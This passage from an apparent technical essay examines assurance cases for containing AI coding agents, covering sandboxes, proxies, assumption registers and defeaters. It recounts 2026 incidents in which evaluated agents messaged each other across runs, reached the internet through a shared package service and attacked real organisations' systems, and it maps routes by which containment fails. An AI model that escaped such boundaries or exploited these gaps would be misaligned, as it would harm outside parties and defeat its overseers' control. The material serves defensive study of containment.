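| 2. Processes, no bypass | New: which processes the tool servers can start on the user's computer |
| 3. Virtual machine, no tampering | New: whether the loop can change the machine's settings or shared folders |
| 4. Virtual machine, correct | Existing evidence applies if the machine itself is unchanged |
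| 5. Network, no bypass | New: where traffic from the loop and tool servers goes |
| 6. Credentials, no bypass | New: whether the loop or tool servers can read passwords stored on the computer |
| 7 and 8. Proxy, no tampering and correct | Existing evidence applies to traffic from inside the virtual machine |
| 9. Shared services, no bypass | New: which databases and other programs the tool servers can use |
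| 10. People, no bypass | New: whether a user can now grant an exception through the loop |
| 11 and 12. Controller, no tampering and correct | New: review and tests of the loop in its new position |

The evidence still holds for only three of the twelve leaves. The side-claim that there are no other routes also needs rechecking, since the tool servers may have added one. Some of the new evidence might be easy to collect. If the loop only passes commands to the virtual machine and displays the replies, one code review could support several leaves.

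The tool servers are harder to deal with. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. An assurance case could likewise exclude the servers from its top claim, but the exclusion would have to be explicit. Otherwise a customer might reasonably assume that "Cowork runs in a virtual machine" applies to everything Cowork can do.

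### Continuous rechecking and its cost

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concludes that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because gaps can appear through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. OpenAI had seen a boundary fail again soon after repairs. It finished a set of fixes on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and its agents were on the public internet from 8 July.

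Two changes that look harmless could break the coding agent's containment. On Monday, one team lets the agent save downloaded packages in a cache to speed up its tests. On Thursday, another team lets the build server install packages from the same cache. Neither change modifies the sandbox or the proxy, but together they make leaf 9 false, because the agent can now reach the build server without going through the controller.

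OpenAI recommends that companies use their own AI agents to keep trying to break the properties an environment is supposed to have. Such agents could find combinations of changes that no single team would think to check. Their failure to find a gap is useful evidence only if they would probably have found one that existed, so the security team should regularly plant a gap in a test copy of the environment and see whether the agents find it.

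Rechecking at this pace could take more expert time than a supplier has. Computing time may be manageable, since thirty thousand automated tests at one second each take little more than eight hours. But suppose a release affects nine leaves and a reviewer needs two days to reassess each one. The review would take eighteen working days, and a supplier that releases a new version every two weeks has only ten. A team in that position may be tempted to copy last month's evidence into the new case.

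Developers can help keep the case valid by designing the harness so that most changes don't affect the evidence or the claims it directly supports. If the sandbox, proxy and controller are small and rarely change, developers can revise the prompts and user interface freely. Switching to a new model also leaves most of the evidence intact, apart from adversarial tests that depended on the old model's skill. To make arguments reusable too, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes that experts assess common types of argument once, so that later cases only have to show that the argument applies.

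When a change does affect the leaves and the new evidence isn't ready, the supplier can temporarily restrict the agent. Ratiu and colleagues list similar responses for cars, from reducing speeds to grounding the whole fleet. For the coding agent, the supplier could disable a new tool or host until someone has tested it, and the evidence for the old configuration would still apply.

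## Finding and checking unstated assumptions

When two teams opened the package cache to the agent and the build server, neither broke a rule in the assurance case. The build team assumed that everything in the cache came from the registry. That assumption wasn't written in the case, so nobody checked it when the agent gained permission to write to the cache.

### Where assumptions hide

Unstated assumptions are easy to miss in context notes, where a reader may mistake a factual claim for a definition. For example, the note "Test environment: offline virtual machine" includes the claim that the machine has no network connection.

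A supplier's promise can also become an unstated assumption in a case. For example, a supplier might call its product "isolated", and the customer might copy the word into the case without asking what it covers. Customers who want something better than the supplier's label often can't get it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier AI developers don't currently publish safety cases for their models that customers could build on.

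Default settings are harder to spot because many configuration files list only the options that someone changed. A reviewer could read every line of such a file for Claude Code without learning that, by default, the tool runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox fails to start.

Finally, unstated assumptions can lie in the gap between two teams' modules. The sandbox team might assume that the proxy handles name lookups, while the proxy team assumes that the sandbox blocks them. Each module looks complete to the team that wrote it. Raftari makes a similar point about tools and permissions, which can each seem acceptable when reviewed separately but still combine into an open path.

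### Premises that failed in 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations relied on the claim that an agent without internet access could reach neither the internet nor agents in other runs. The company treated a shared internal package service as harmless, but agents could use it to do both. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage on 5 July did not know about the messages. The claim went uncorrected until 20 July, ten weeks after the first message, when the company connected its agents to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

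Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Such signs are easier to recognise when someone has written down the assumption they contradict.

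In its own evaluations, Anthropic relied on the claim that Claude could attack only fictional targets. This claim depended on a test environment having no internet access. The environment, run by an outside evaluation company called Irregular, did have access, and Claude reached the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the earliest of these incidents, from April, about three months after it happened. Its first review missed another incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

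In this case, Anthropic's prompt stated the premise that Claude had no internet access, but nobody checked whether it was true. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review without a complaint from the affected organisations, but not until two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

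Google's tests of Gemini at Irregular relied on the same claim and premise. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini reached three real companies in May. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, so the failure seems to have gone unnoticed for about two months or more. Google confirmed it publicly in September.

The companies describe the cause in slightly different ways. In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned only a misconfiguration in the partner's environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says internet access was made available unintentionally. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says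 Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)). An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access.

These accounts are compatible because, if access is on by default, someone has to turn it off, and each side could have believed that the other had done so. In that case, the premise was hidden in a default setting, a supplier's promise and a gap between teams. Sabin also links Irregular to similar incidents with models from OpenAI and Meta. One developer's trust in a supplier is poor evidence for another developer if both rely on the same unchecked setting.

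Two premises about Claude Code also failed. One was that nothing in a project folder runs before the user trusts the folder. The claim that users decide which folders to trust relied on this premise. Anthropic now delays reading a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder, and advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

The other premise was that the user's instructions are safe. Claude Code's model-level defences check actions against what the user wants, so they detected nothing wrong when an employee pasted in an attacker's prompt during the February exercise. Anthropic noticed this failure quickly because the exercise was designed to find it. When staff then shared the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. That remark exposed another premise, that a discussion among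 employees would not reach an agent.

### Turning the argument into questions

A developer can look for such premises systematically, starting with the side-claims. For example, the proxy argument has the side-claim that the proxy's settings do not change after the configuration check. The developer can ask who or what could change the settings after the check, and how the developer would find out. This is better than asking whether the settings stay the same, because it requires a list of people, programs and alarms rather than a simple "yes".

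A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can produce more questions of this type. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants. A team goes through the plant's diagram pipe by pipe and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "Reverse flow", for example, prompts the team to ask what could push a chemical backwards and what would happen then. In an assurance case, each statement takes the place of a pipe. Here are seven guide words applied to the statement "The package registry supplies packages to the agent":

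| Guide word | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | What happens if the registry doesn't respond? | The installer may try another host |
| As well as | What else can the agent do with the registry? | It may be able to store files there |
| Other than | Could something else answer in the registry's place? | A local cache may supply old packages |
| Reverse | What passes from the agent to the registry? | The names of the packages it requests |
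| Part of | Which downloads avoid the proxy? | Add-on tools may fetch their own updates |
| Before | What does the machine download before the proxy starts? | Components of the harness |
| After | What remains once the task has ended? | A process that a package started |

The guide word OpenAI needed seems to be "as well as", because Raftari finds that OpenAI's package service supplied packages but also offered agents a way to gain privileges and served as a memory that separate runs could share. However, it is much easier to pick the right guide word after an incident.

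Barrett and colleagues suggest applying guide words to every claim, assumption and item of evidence in a case. They developed their method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company with an AI coding agent, but did not measure whether guide words help people find more hidden premises. The method takes little time, though. The coding agent's twelve leaves and the side-claim about routes make thirteen statements, so applying seven guide words to each produces 91 questions. At five minutes per question, a team could discuss them all in a working day.

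Barrett and colleagues also list prompts for finding facts that an author has left out. One is to check whether the case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". For instance, an author could make leaf 9 easy to support by declaring the build server out of scope. A reviewer should then ask who is responsible for the server. Barrett and colleagues treat a decision-maker's vague unease about a case as a reason to search further. If the unease remains after the search, it goes into the case as a defeater.

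Guide words work only on statements that someone has already written. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson helped develop, starts from the system instead and can reveal a part that the case never mentions. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who or what controls each process, with the commands that go out and the information that comes back. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm if someone:

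- fails to give it when it is needed
- gives it when it is unsafe
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long

Finally, they ask why a controller would make that mistake. A common reason is that the controller has a false belief about the process and receives no information that would correct it.

In Anthropic's evaluations, the command "start the test" was unsafe when the environment had internet access, and the people giving it believed the environment was closed. An STPA diagram would have shown an arrow for the command but no feedback arrow for the actual state of the network. For the coding agent, a similar diagram would include the person who accepts commits. The analysts would have to draw what happens after a commit is accepted, which would lead them to the build server.

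STPA takes longer than a guide-word study and needs people who know the whole installation. A supplier could reasonably do an STPA when it designs the harness and after large changes, and a guide-word study whenever someone edits the argument.

### A register of assumptions

Each premise that these methods reveal needs an entry in a register. Here are four entries for the coding agent, one from each hiding place:

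| Assumption | Owner | Check | Expiry | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running agent has the settings in the approved file (context note) | Security team | Compare the live settings with the file before each task | End of the task | Evidence about configuration C doesn't apply; stop the agent |
| The registry lets the agent download packages and do nothing else (supplier's promise) | Platform team | Try to leave a harmless file there in one run and read it in another | 30 days, or any update to the registry | Separate runs could share secrets; block the registry |
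| The harness exits if the sandbox cannot start (default setting) | Harness team | Disable the sandbox on a test machine and start a task | Next release of the harness | Leaves 1 and 2 could be false; keep the previous release |
| The build server runs no commit that a person hasn't accepted (gap between teams) | Build team | Submit a harmless unaccepted commit and see whether anything runs | 30 days, or any change to the build rules | Leaf 9 is false; disconnect the build server |

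An assumption's owner should be someone who can change what the assumption describes, which usually rules out the author of the case. Only the build team would know that a colleague had added a new automatic build on Thursday. Other people can also report contrary evidence to the owner. If OpenAI had listed "separate runs cannot communicate" in a register with an owner's name beside it, the team that saw the messages in May would have known whom to tell.

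Checking an assumption should mean trying to show that it is false, and its expiry date should depend on how soon it could become false. Anthropic notes that a locally installed tool stays the same if the customer pins its version, whereas a tool on someone else's server can change at any time after the customer approves it. An assumption about the remote tool therefore needs an expiry date, while one about the local tool can last until the next upgrade.

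Writing down the consequence of a failed check in advance saves time if the check fails and shows which entries deserve the most attention. When decision-makers may not understand something in a case, Barrett and colleagues ask them whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. The same questions work for assumptions. A customer may not know how the registry compresses its files, but the decision to deploy the agent doesn't depend on that.

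Some entries will be simplifications that the author knows to be false, such as the assumption that the processor leaks no information through timing. It is useful to check whether such an assumption is, as Barrett and colleagues put it, "true enough" for the decision.

The register must be stored where the agent cannot write to it. Many teams keep such documents in the project's repository, which this agent is allowed to edit.

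### Making a supplier's premises binding

A register records only the assumptions the customer has noticed. The customer also needs the supplier's own list of assumptions and a reason to act on it. In the railway industry, the application conditions of EN 50129 provide both.

Irregular could have given its customers the condition "Isolation controls must be switched on for any test described as offline" and named the party responsible for switching them on. Anthropic and Google would then have needed a record that someone had done so for their particular test. Either the record would have been missing or someone would have had to sign a false one, and both are easier to discover than a misunderstanding.

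Computer scientists have a more exact form of the same idea, the assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption *A* about a component's surroundings with a guarantee *G* about the component. The component must satisfy *G* in any surroundings that satisfy *A*, but the supplier promises nothing about how it behaves in other surroundings.

Suppose the sandbox has the contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) and the proxy has the contract (*A*₂, *G*₂):

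- *A*₁: The kernel enforces its rules on every process.
- *G*₁: The agent's processes can connect only to the proxy.
- *A*₂: Every connection from the agent arrives at the proxy, and the registry's download function cannot store data for other runs.
- *G*₂: The agent's network traffic can only fetch packages.

Let *W* stand for the facts that the customer has established about the rest of the installation. The two contracts fit together if:

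*W* ⇒ *A*₁ and (*W* ∧ *G*₁) ⇒ *A*₂

The customer derives *A*₁ from *W*, so the sandbox guarantees *G*₁. *W* and *G*₁ imply *A*₂, so the proxy guarantees *G*₂. *G*₁ covers the first half of *A*₂, that all connections arrive at the proxy, but neither contract covers the second half, about the registry. The registry assumption therefore has to be part of *W*, and the customer can see that somebody must check it. In a prose argument, the same gap could easily go unnoticed.

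Sometimes two components rely on each other. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's guarantee may depend on nobody having taken over the proxy and used it to change the sandbox's rules. The proxy's guarantee in turn depends on the sandbox keeping the agent away from the proxy's files. Although this dependence is circular, the reasoning is valid if both guarantees hold at the start and each holds for one more step whenever the other has held so far, because neither component can then be the first to fail. The argument fails if either guarantee does not hold at the start, which is when the premise about trusted folders failed in Claude Code.

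With contracts, a new version can also replace the old one without further argument if it needs no new assumptions and keeps every existing guarantee. If version 3.2 of the proxy works correctly only when the registry never redirects a request, and version 3.1 didn't have this requirement, the customer has to check that the registry meets it before updating.

A contract still includes only what its writers thought of. A guarantee that OpenAI's package service "supplies the requested packages" would have been true but useless for containment, which requires guarantees about what a component does not do. Suppliers rarely offer guarantees of that kind.

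### Checking premises while the agent runs

Raftari concludes from the 2026 incidents that developers should verify a boundary while the agent is operating rather than assume it holds. The proposal includes turning the written scope of a task into rules that software can enforce, checking those rules before the run, and requiring fresh approval when the evidence changes. Raftari presents this as a research programme with hypotheses to test, and there are no results yet.

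The easiest premises to check are facts about the agent's own machine. Before each task, a program outside the sandbox can confirm that the sandbox is running, compare its settings with the approved file, and try to reach a known outside address from where the agent's commands will run. If the attempt succeeds, the harness should not start. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal its problem sooner. The check takes seconds, and it would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular before the model took its first action.

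It would not have helped OpenAI much. A direct connection to the internet would have failed, as intended, but the false premise was about a service the agents were allowed to use. Checking that premise means testing what each permitted service can do, as in the second row of the register.

How often a premise is checked also matters. A program that checks the proxy's settings once a minute can leave the wrong settings in place for up to a minute, which is long enough for the agent to leak a password. The proxy should therefore refuse to load settings that lack a valid signature, which prevents the problem instead of reporting it afterwards. Less frequent checks suit premises whose failure gives the agent no immediate advantage.

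Other premises concern things outside the customer's control or knowledge. No program can confirm that the kernel has no undiscovered flaw, that the registry's owner won't add an upload function later, or that the person accepting a commit has read it. The security team could get some evidence on the last of these by occasionally submitting a change with an obvious fault and counting how many reviewers accept it. For undiscovered flaws, the customer can only watch for announcements and limit the damage in the meantime.

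### When the list is incomplete

No list of assumptions is ever complete, and an assumption that no guide word suggested may cause the next incident. A long register may even make matters worse if readers take its length as a sign that nothing is missing.

One response is to limit the damage a false premise could do, which doesn't require knowing in advance which premise will fail. Anthropic calls this capping the "blast radius". Cowork's virtual machine, for example, holds only a limited token for the session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Similarly, the coding agent's machine could hold no production passwords, stop after two hours and work on a copy of the repository that someone else has backed up.

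A fallback limit has to work even when the main boundary fails. If the sandbox enforces the two-hour limit, an agent that escapes the sandbox also escapes the limit, so the cloud provider or another machine should enforce it. Developers should also be careful about removing a fallback because they trust the boundary. Anthropic ran its evaluations without the safeguards it uses on released models, which it says would have blocked the behaviour. It considered this safe only if the evaluation was properly contained, so it relied on the premise about internet access to justify removing safeguards that would have protected against that premise being wrong.

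Another reply is to state the remaining doubt instead of hiding it, and if possible to estimate it. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation for faults that remain after code inspections. Suppose two teams search the coding agent's case separately. One finds 20 assumptions and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is:

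20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 assumptions between them, so by this estimate about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation treats all assumptions as equally easy to find. A premise so familiar that neither team thinks to question it will be missing from both lists and from the estimate. Even so, a customer learns more from a list of 25 assumptions with an estimate that at least five are missing than from the list alone.

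Developers can also learn from each other's failed premises. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the relevant developers by the end of the month. Within about ten days, one company's disclosure had led others to discover a false premise that had been in place for months. Google did not announce its incident at first, reportedly because it judged that the affected companies had suffered no damage. But other developers needed to know which premise had failed, even if the failure caused no damage.

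## Countering confirmation bias

Guide words and registers help only people who are willing to find something wrong. The author of an assurance case usually works for the company that wants to release the product, and their job is to show that the product has the stated property.

In 2011, Nancy Leveson argued that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. Suppose a supplier asks an engineer to show that all of a coding agent's traffic goes through the proxy. The engineer might attach a log of 500 refused requests, even though the log covers only traffic that reached the proxy. An engineer asked to show that some traffic avoids the proxy would instead record everything leaving the machine.

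*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists two related problems that Leveson raised. Some companies write the safety case only after finishing the product, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. Some also treat the case as paperwork, so nobody expects the work to reveal a flaw. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

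In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contribution to a mailing-list debate, Ladkin (2014) objects to broader uses of the term "confirmation bias". He reserves it for a cycle in which people believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world accordingly and end up believing it more. Sandbox testing can fit even this narrower definition. Engineers who believe a sandbox holds may try only ordinary commands, see it block them all and become more confident.

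### The Nimrod review

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan. In his 2009 independent review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that preparing it with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the crash.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) quotes the Nimrod review's finding that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". An engineer who assumes this sees an unfinished hazard analysis as missing paperwork rather than a possible danger. A supplier could easily make the same assumption about a sandbox that has run for a year without a reported escape.

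The crash shows that a safety case can fail badly, but Haddon-Cave did not reject safety cases. He blamed the way people had prepared this one, and wanted future cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

### Practice or notation

Hawkins also blames practice more than notation. Haddon-Cave found that the purpose of safety cases was clear but that engineers had little practical guidance on how to build one. According to Hawkins, existing notations already provide everything a good case needs, including a way to record challenges. But authors usually leave the challenges to reviewers, who see the case only when it is finished.

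Hawkins proposes that after breaking down each claim, the author list the significant challenges to that step. The author can then deal with each challenge by showing that it is invalid, changing the system or the argument, arguing separately that the disputed item deserves confidence, adding a claim about how people will operate the system, or arranging to monitor for the problem in use.

Hawkins applies the method to a simple case for an insulin pump. One challenge is that users might modify the pump, and the developers answer it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another is that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the developers' list. They have no answer, so they add the hazard to the list and a new claim to the case. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of answered challenges but hiding it from the main diagram, so it does not distract readers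 from the central argument.

Hawkins has not yet tested the method on a more complex system or with independent authors, so the pump example shows only how the method is supposed to work. As a York researcher, Hawkins also has some stake in defending GSN.

Hobbs ran an experiment on whether notation influences how people structure their arguments. The published abstract gives no design, number of participants or result. Hobbs later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. This does not establish how large the effect was, or whether people using CAE or plain text would have shown less bias. The dispute over whether practice or notation causes the bias therefore remains open.

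### Three kinds of defeater

Another approach is for authors to look for reasons to doubt a claim and then try to remove them, as Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose in *Eliminative Induction*. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Its use in assurance cases is now called eliminative argumentation.

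Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, which they illustrate with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird":

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Tweety might be a penguin.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Tweety might belong to a species that flies but be too young to do so.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety might be a bat.

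Each kind of defeater needs a different answer. To remove a rebutting defeater, the author has to show that the counterexample does not occur, or change the system so that it cannot. An undercutting defeater reveals a missing condition, which the author can add to the argument and support, much like a side-claim in CAE. An undermining defeater requires checking the evidence itself, such as whether the testers used the current version.

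Goodenough and colleagues then count the doubts. In one example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that recorded no user errors. The authors identify six defeaters:

| Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The reviewed design is not the current one | Removed |
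| Expert review | The review process was deficient | Removed |
| Logs | The logs are inaccurate | Removed |
| Logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Removed |
| Logs | The users were not typical | Open |
| Logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Open |

When four of six doubts about a claim have been resolved, Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6 and read it as "four out of six". This is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. They care less about the total than about the two doubts still open, because those are what the developer should investigate next.

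The count gives every doubt equal weight. An author could add ten trivial doubts to the keypad case, remove them all and report 14|16, although the same two problems would remain. It also includes only the doubts somebody thought of. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, accept that nobody will identify every defeater, just as no hazard analysis is likely to find every hazard. In practice, authors stop looking when they think no further doubt is credible, and that judgement can also be biased.

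The method is more useful for excluding irrelevant evidence, because a successful test counts only once the author explains which doubt it removes. For example, the 84% fall in Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't remove any doubt about whether its sandbox can contain the agent.

### Counter-cases in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument and lets developers and reviewers attach doubts to any part of it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how someone can start with a vague doubt, sharpen it into a specific defeater, and then build a counter-case. A counter-case is an argument, with its own evidence, that the defeater is correct.

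If the counter-case succeeds, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the system, unless they can justify accepting the flaw as a small enough residual risk. If it fails, the defeater no longer affects the argument, but the developers can keep it as a note for later reviewers with the same worry. A counter-case can have its own defeaters, so the dispute can go through several rounds.

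Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all fine. One defeater is that these three facts are not enough, since any of the parts could fail next month. Investigating it shows that the original claim was too vague and should have included how long the light would keep working.

A defeater makes the claim it attacks "unsupported" if it is still open or if its counter-case succeeds. This status spreads up to the top claim, so a single unanswered doubt keeps the whole case open. This stops an author from leaving an awkward doubt in an appendix and declaring the case complete.

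An unsupported claim may still be true. If a test log turns out to be worthless, for example, the proxy may still work perfectly. Ladkin similarly notes that some systems prove safe in operation even though the arguments for their safety have many flaws. To show that a claim is false, Bloomfield and colleagues require either evidence that contradicts it or an "exact" defeater, which states the claim's direct opposite.

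GSN also has an extension for recording challenges, but experts must judge how a challenge affects the rest of the case. With either notation, somebody still has to think of the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, but leave methods for finding doubts to a separate document.

### What QNX found

QNX, which belongs to BlackBerry, makes an operating system that needs safety certificates. Between 2010 and 2016, it prepared six assurance cases for the product, all of which satisfied the auditors. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that QNX then added eliminative induction to its GSN cases, starting with the 2018 certification, and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and QNX sent the certification body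 thirteen formal requests to continue while it worked on them.

QNX required programmers to run an automatic check on their code and publish the results before review. In earlier years, it had asked programmers whether they followed this rule, and they had said yes. In 2018, it asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone hadn't. Some replied that people did not always publish new results after changing their code at a reviewer's request. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

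The new question worked because it gave the programmers a reason to mention the gap they already knew about. A harness supplier could ask its staff, "When did you last see the agent do something outside the sandbox?" instead of "Does the agent stay inside the sandbox?"

Hobbs's account is encouraging but has no comparison group. Another new method, or a fresh look after two years, might also have found some of the problems. Hobbs notes that auditors could have found the problems given as examples without using eliminative induction, but they hadn't. The account also comes from the company itself, although a company has little reason to exaggerate how many problems it had missed.

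### Five defeaters for one leaf

Leaf 6 of the coding agent's case is the claim that every password and key stays outside the sandbox, where only the proxy can use it. Suppose testers put dummy passwords in the usual storage places outside the sandbox, run a set of tasks and then search the sandbox. They find no dummies, and the author concludes that real passwords stay outside too. A team looking for defeaters might produce this list:

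| Defeater | What it attacks | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old version of a file in the repository contains a real password | Claim | A scan finds one; the company cancels it and scans each repository before a task | Removed by a change |
| The registry's error messages repeat the password that the proxy added | Claim | The proxy replaces these messages with its own, as a test with an imitation registry confirms | Removed |
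| The testers searched an older release | Evidence | The recorded hash matches the release in use | Removed |
| The search tool misses compressed or encoded passwords | Evidence | Testers hide 20 of these in the sandbox and the tool finds them all | Removed |
| Laptops hold real passwords in places where testers put no dummies | Inference | Nobody has a complete list of these places | Open |

Four of the five identified defeaters have been eliminated, so the count is 4|5. In Assurance 2.0, the remaining open defeater makes leaf 6 unsupported, which makes the top claim unsupported too. If nobody had thought of that defeater, the author could have reported 4|4, which Goodenough and colleagues would call total confidence.

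The company could answer the last defeater by running the agent on a new virtual machine instead of a developer's laptop. It could then list every password on the machine, because it would have put them there. Accepting the defeater as a residual risk would be harder to justify, since a forgotten password might open the production database. Accepting it would also require an exception in the top claim.

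Even answered defeaters leave some doubt. A search tool that finds all 20 hidden passwords could still miss others. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and an author who wants to finish the case will be tempted to accept it.

### Whether listing doubts removes bias

The closest experimental evidence comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts use a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias. They draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, and focus on the evidence against each one. Like eliminative argumentation, ACH favours the conclusion that best survives attempts to refute it.

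In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested ACH at the research organisation MITRE. They asked 24 people, half of them using ACH, to judge three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Everyone received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and stated their confidence in each explanation after every round. The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how favourably they rated the next round of evidence about it.

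| Participants | Correlation without ACH | Correlation with ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.359 | 0.282 |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.774 | 0.193 |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.176 | 0.303 |

Neither the overall difference nor the apparent increase among experienced analysts was statistically significant. The large reduction among inexperienced people was significant, but it comes from comparing seven people who used ACH with five who did not. The calculation also counted each of them nine times, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

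Cheikes and colleagues also found that participants gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. Participants mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. The author of an assurance case may therefore recognise a defeater, write it down and then judge it less serious than it is. If so, the bias is most dangerous when the author marks defeaters as removed or accepts them as residual risks.

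A larger experiment gave ACH less support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to receive half a day of ACH training or none. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and statistics about each tribe. Of those who used ACH, 36% chose the most probable tribe, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from guessing.

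ACH made the analysts more thorough. It raised the share who identified all the relevant evidence from 68% to 92%, and the share who checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions from 4% to 60%. But only 4% of the ACH group scored the evidence consistently, compared with 44% of the untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could assess. Among the trained analysts, 36% reached a final conclusion that did not match their own working, and only 20% followed the central rule of ACH, which is to choose a hypothesis based solely on the evidence against each one.

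These results suggest that a structured form can help people who are listing doubts about their own system notice more, but may not help them judge better. A supplier also cannot assume that its engineers will follow the method after a short course. However, neither experiment involved an assurance case. The participants received their hypotheses, whereas the author of a case has to think of the defeaters. The participants also had no product to release, so an author's bias could well be stronger.

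Dhami and colleagues recommend considering better-supported alternatives. One is to "consider the opposite", for example by imagining how one would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. A 1984 study found that this made people less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence. QNX's reversed questions are similar, so they may be a more promising part of eliminative argumentation than the count. For the coding agent, an author who accepts a search that found no dummy passwords could ask, "If this search had found a password, would I have blamed the sandbox or the search tool?"

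Teaching people about bias is probably not enough. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, surveyed 60 software professionals and found that they noticed bias more readily in others than in themselves. The researchers then trained 12 people in bias awareness and asked them to work out the hidden rule of a dice game, and confirmation bias was still common. Everyone in the experiment received some training, so the results do not show whether training reduced the bias. If people notice bias more easily in others, someone other than the assurance case's author should look for defeaters.

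### Defeaters from language models

A language model could provide a second opinion quickly and cheaply. In a thesis, Khakzad Shahandashti tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by having it answer 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation and then generate defeaters for cases adapted from earlier publications. The thesis describes the model's performance as proficient.

The thesis assessed the model's defeaters partly by how closely they resembled those that people had already written. This is a reasonable test of whether the model understands the task, but a poor test of how useful it would be to a reviewer, because the most valuable defeater is one that everybody missed, and it would score low for similarity. The thesis also rated how reasonable the defeaters were, which is closer to what a supplier needs to know.

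GPT-4 Turbo is much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these results probably understate what a current model could do. They cannot show by how much, or whether a current model would find the premises that failed in this year's incidents. Testing a model on those incidents now would be difficult because its training data may include reports of them.

A supplier can use a model's defeaters without trusting the model, since engineers can check each one. If a model suggests that error messages might repeat a password, a short test will show whether they do. But a model can also produce hundreds of trivial doubts, and engineers who have to answer them all may start to dismiss them without much thought, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

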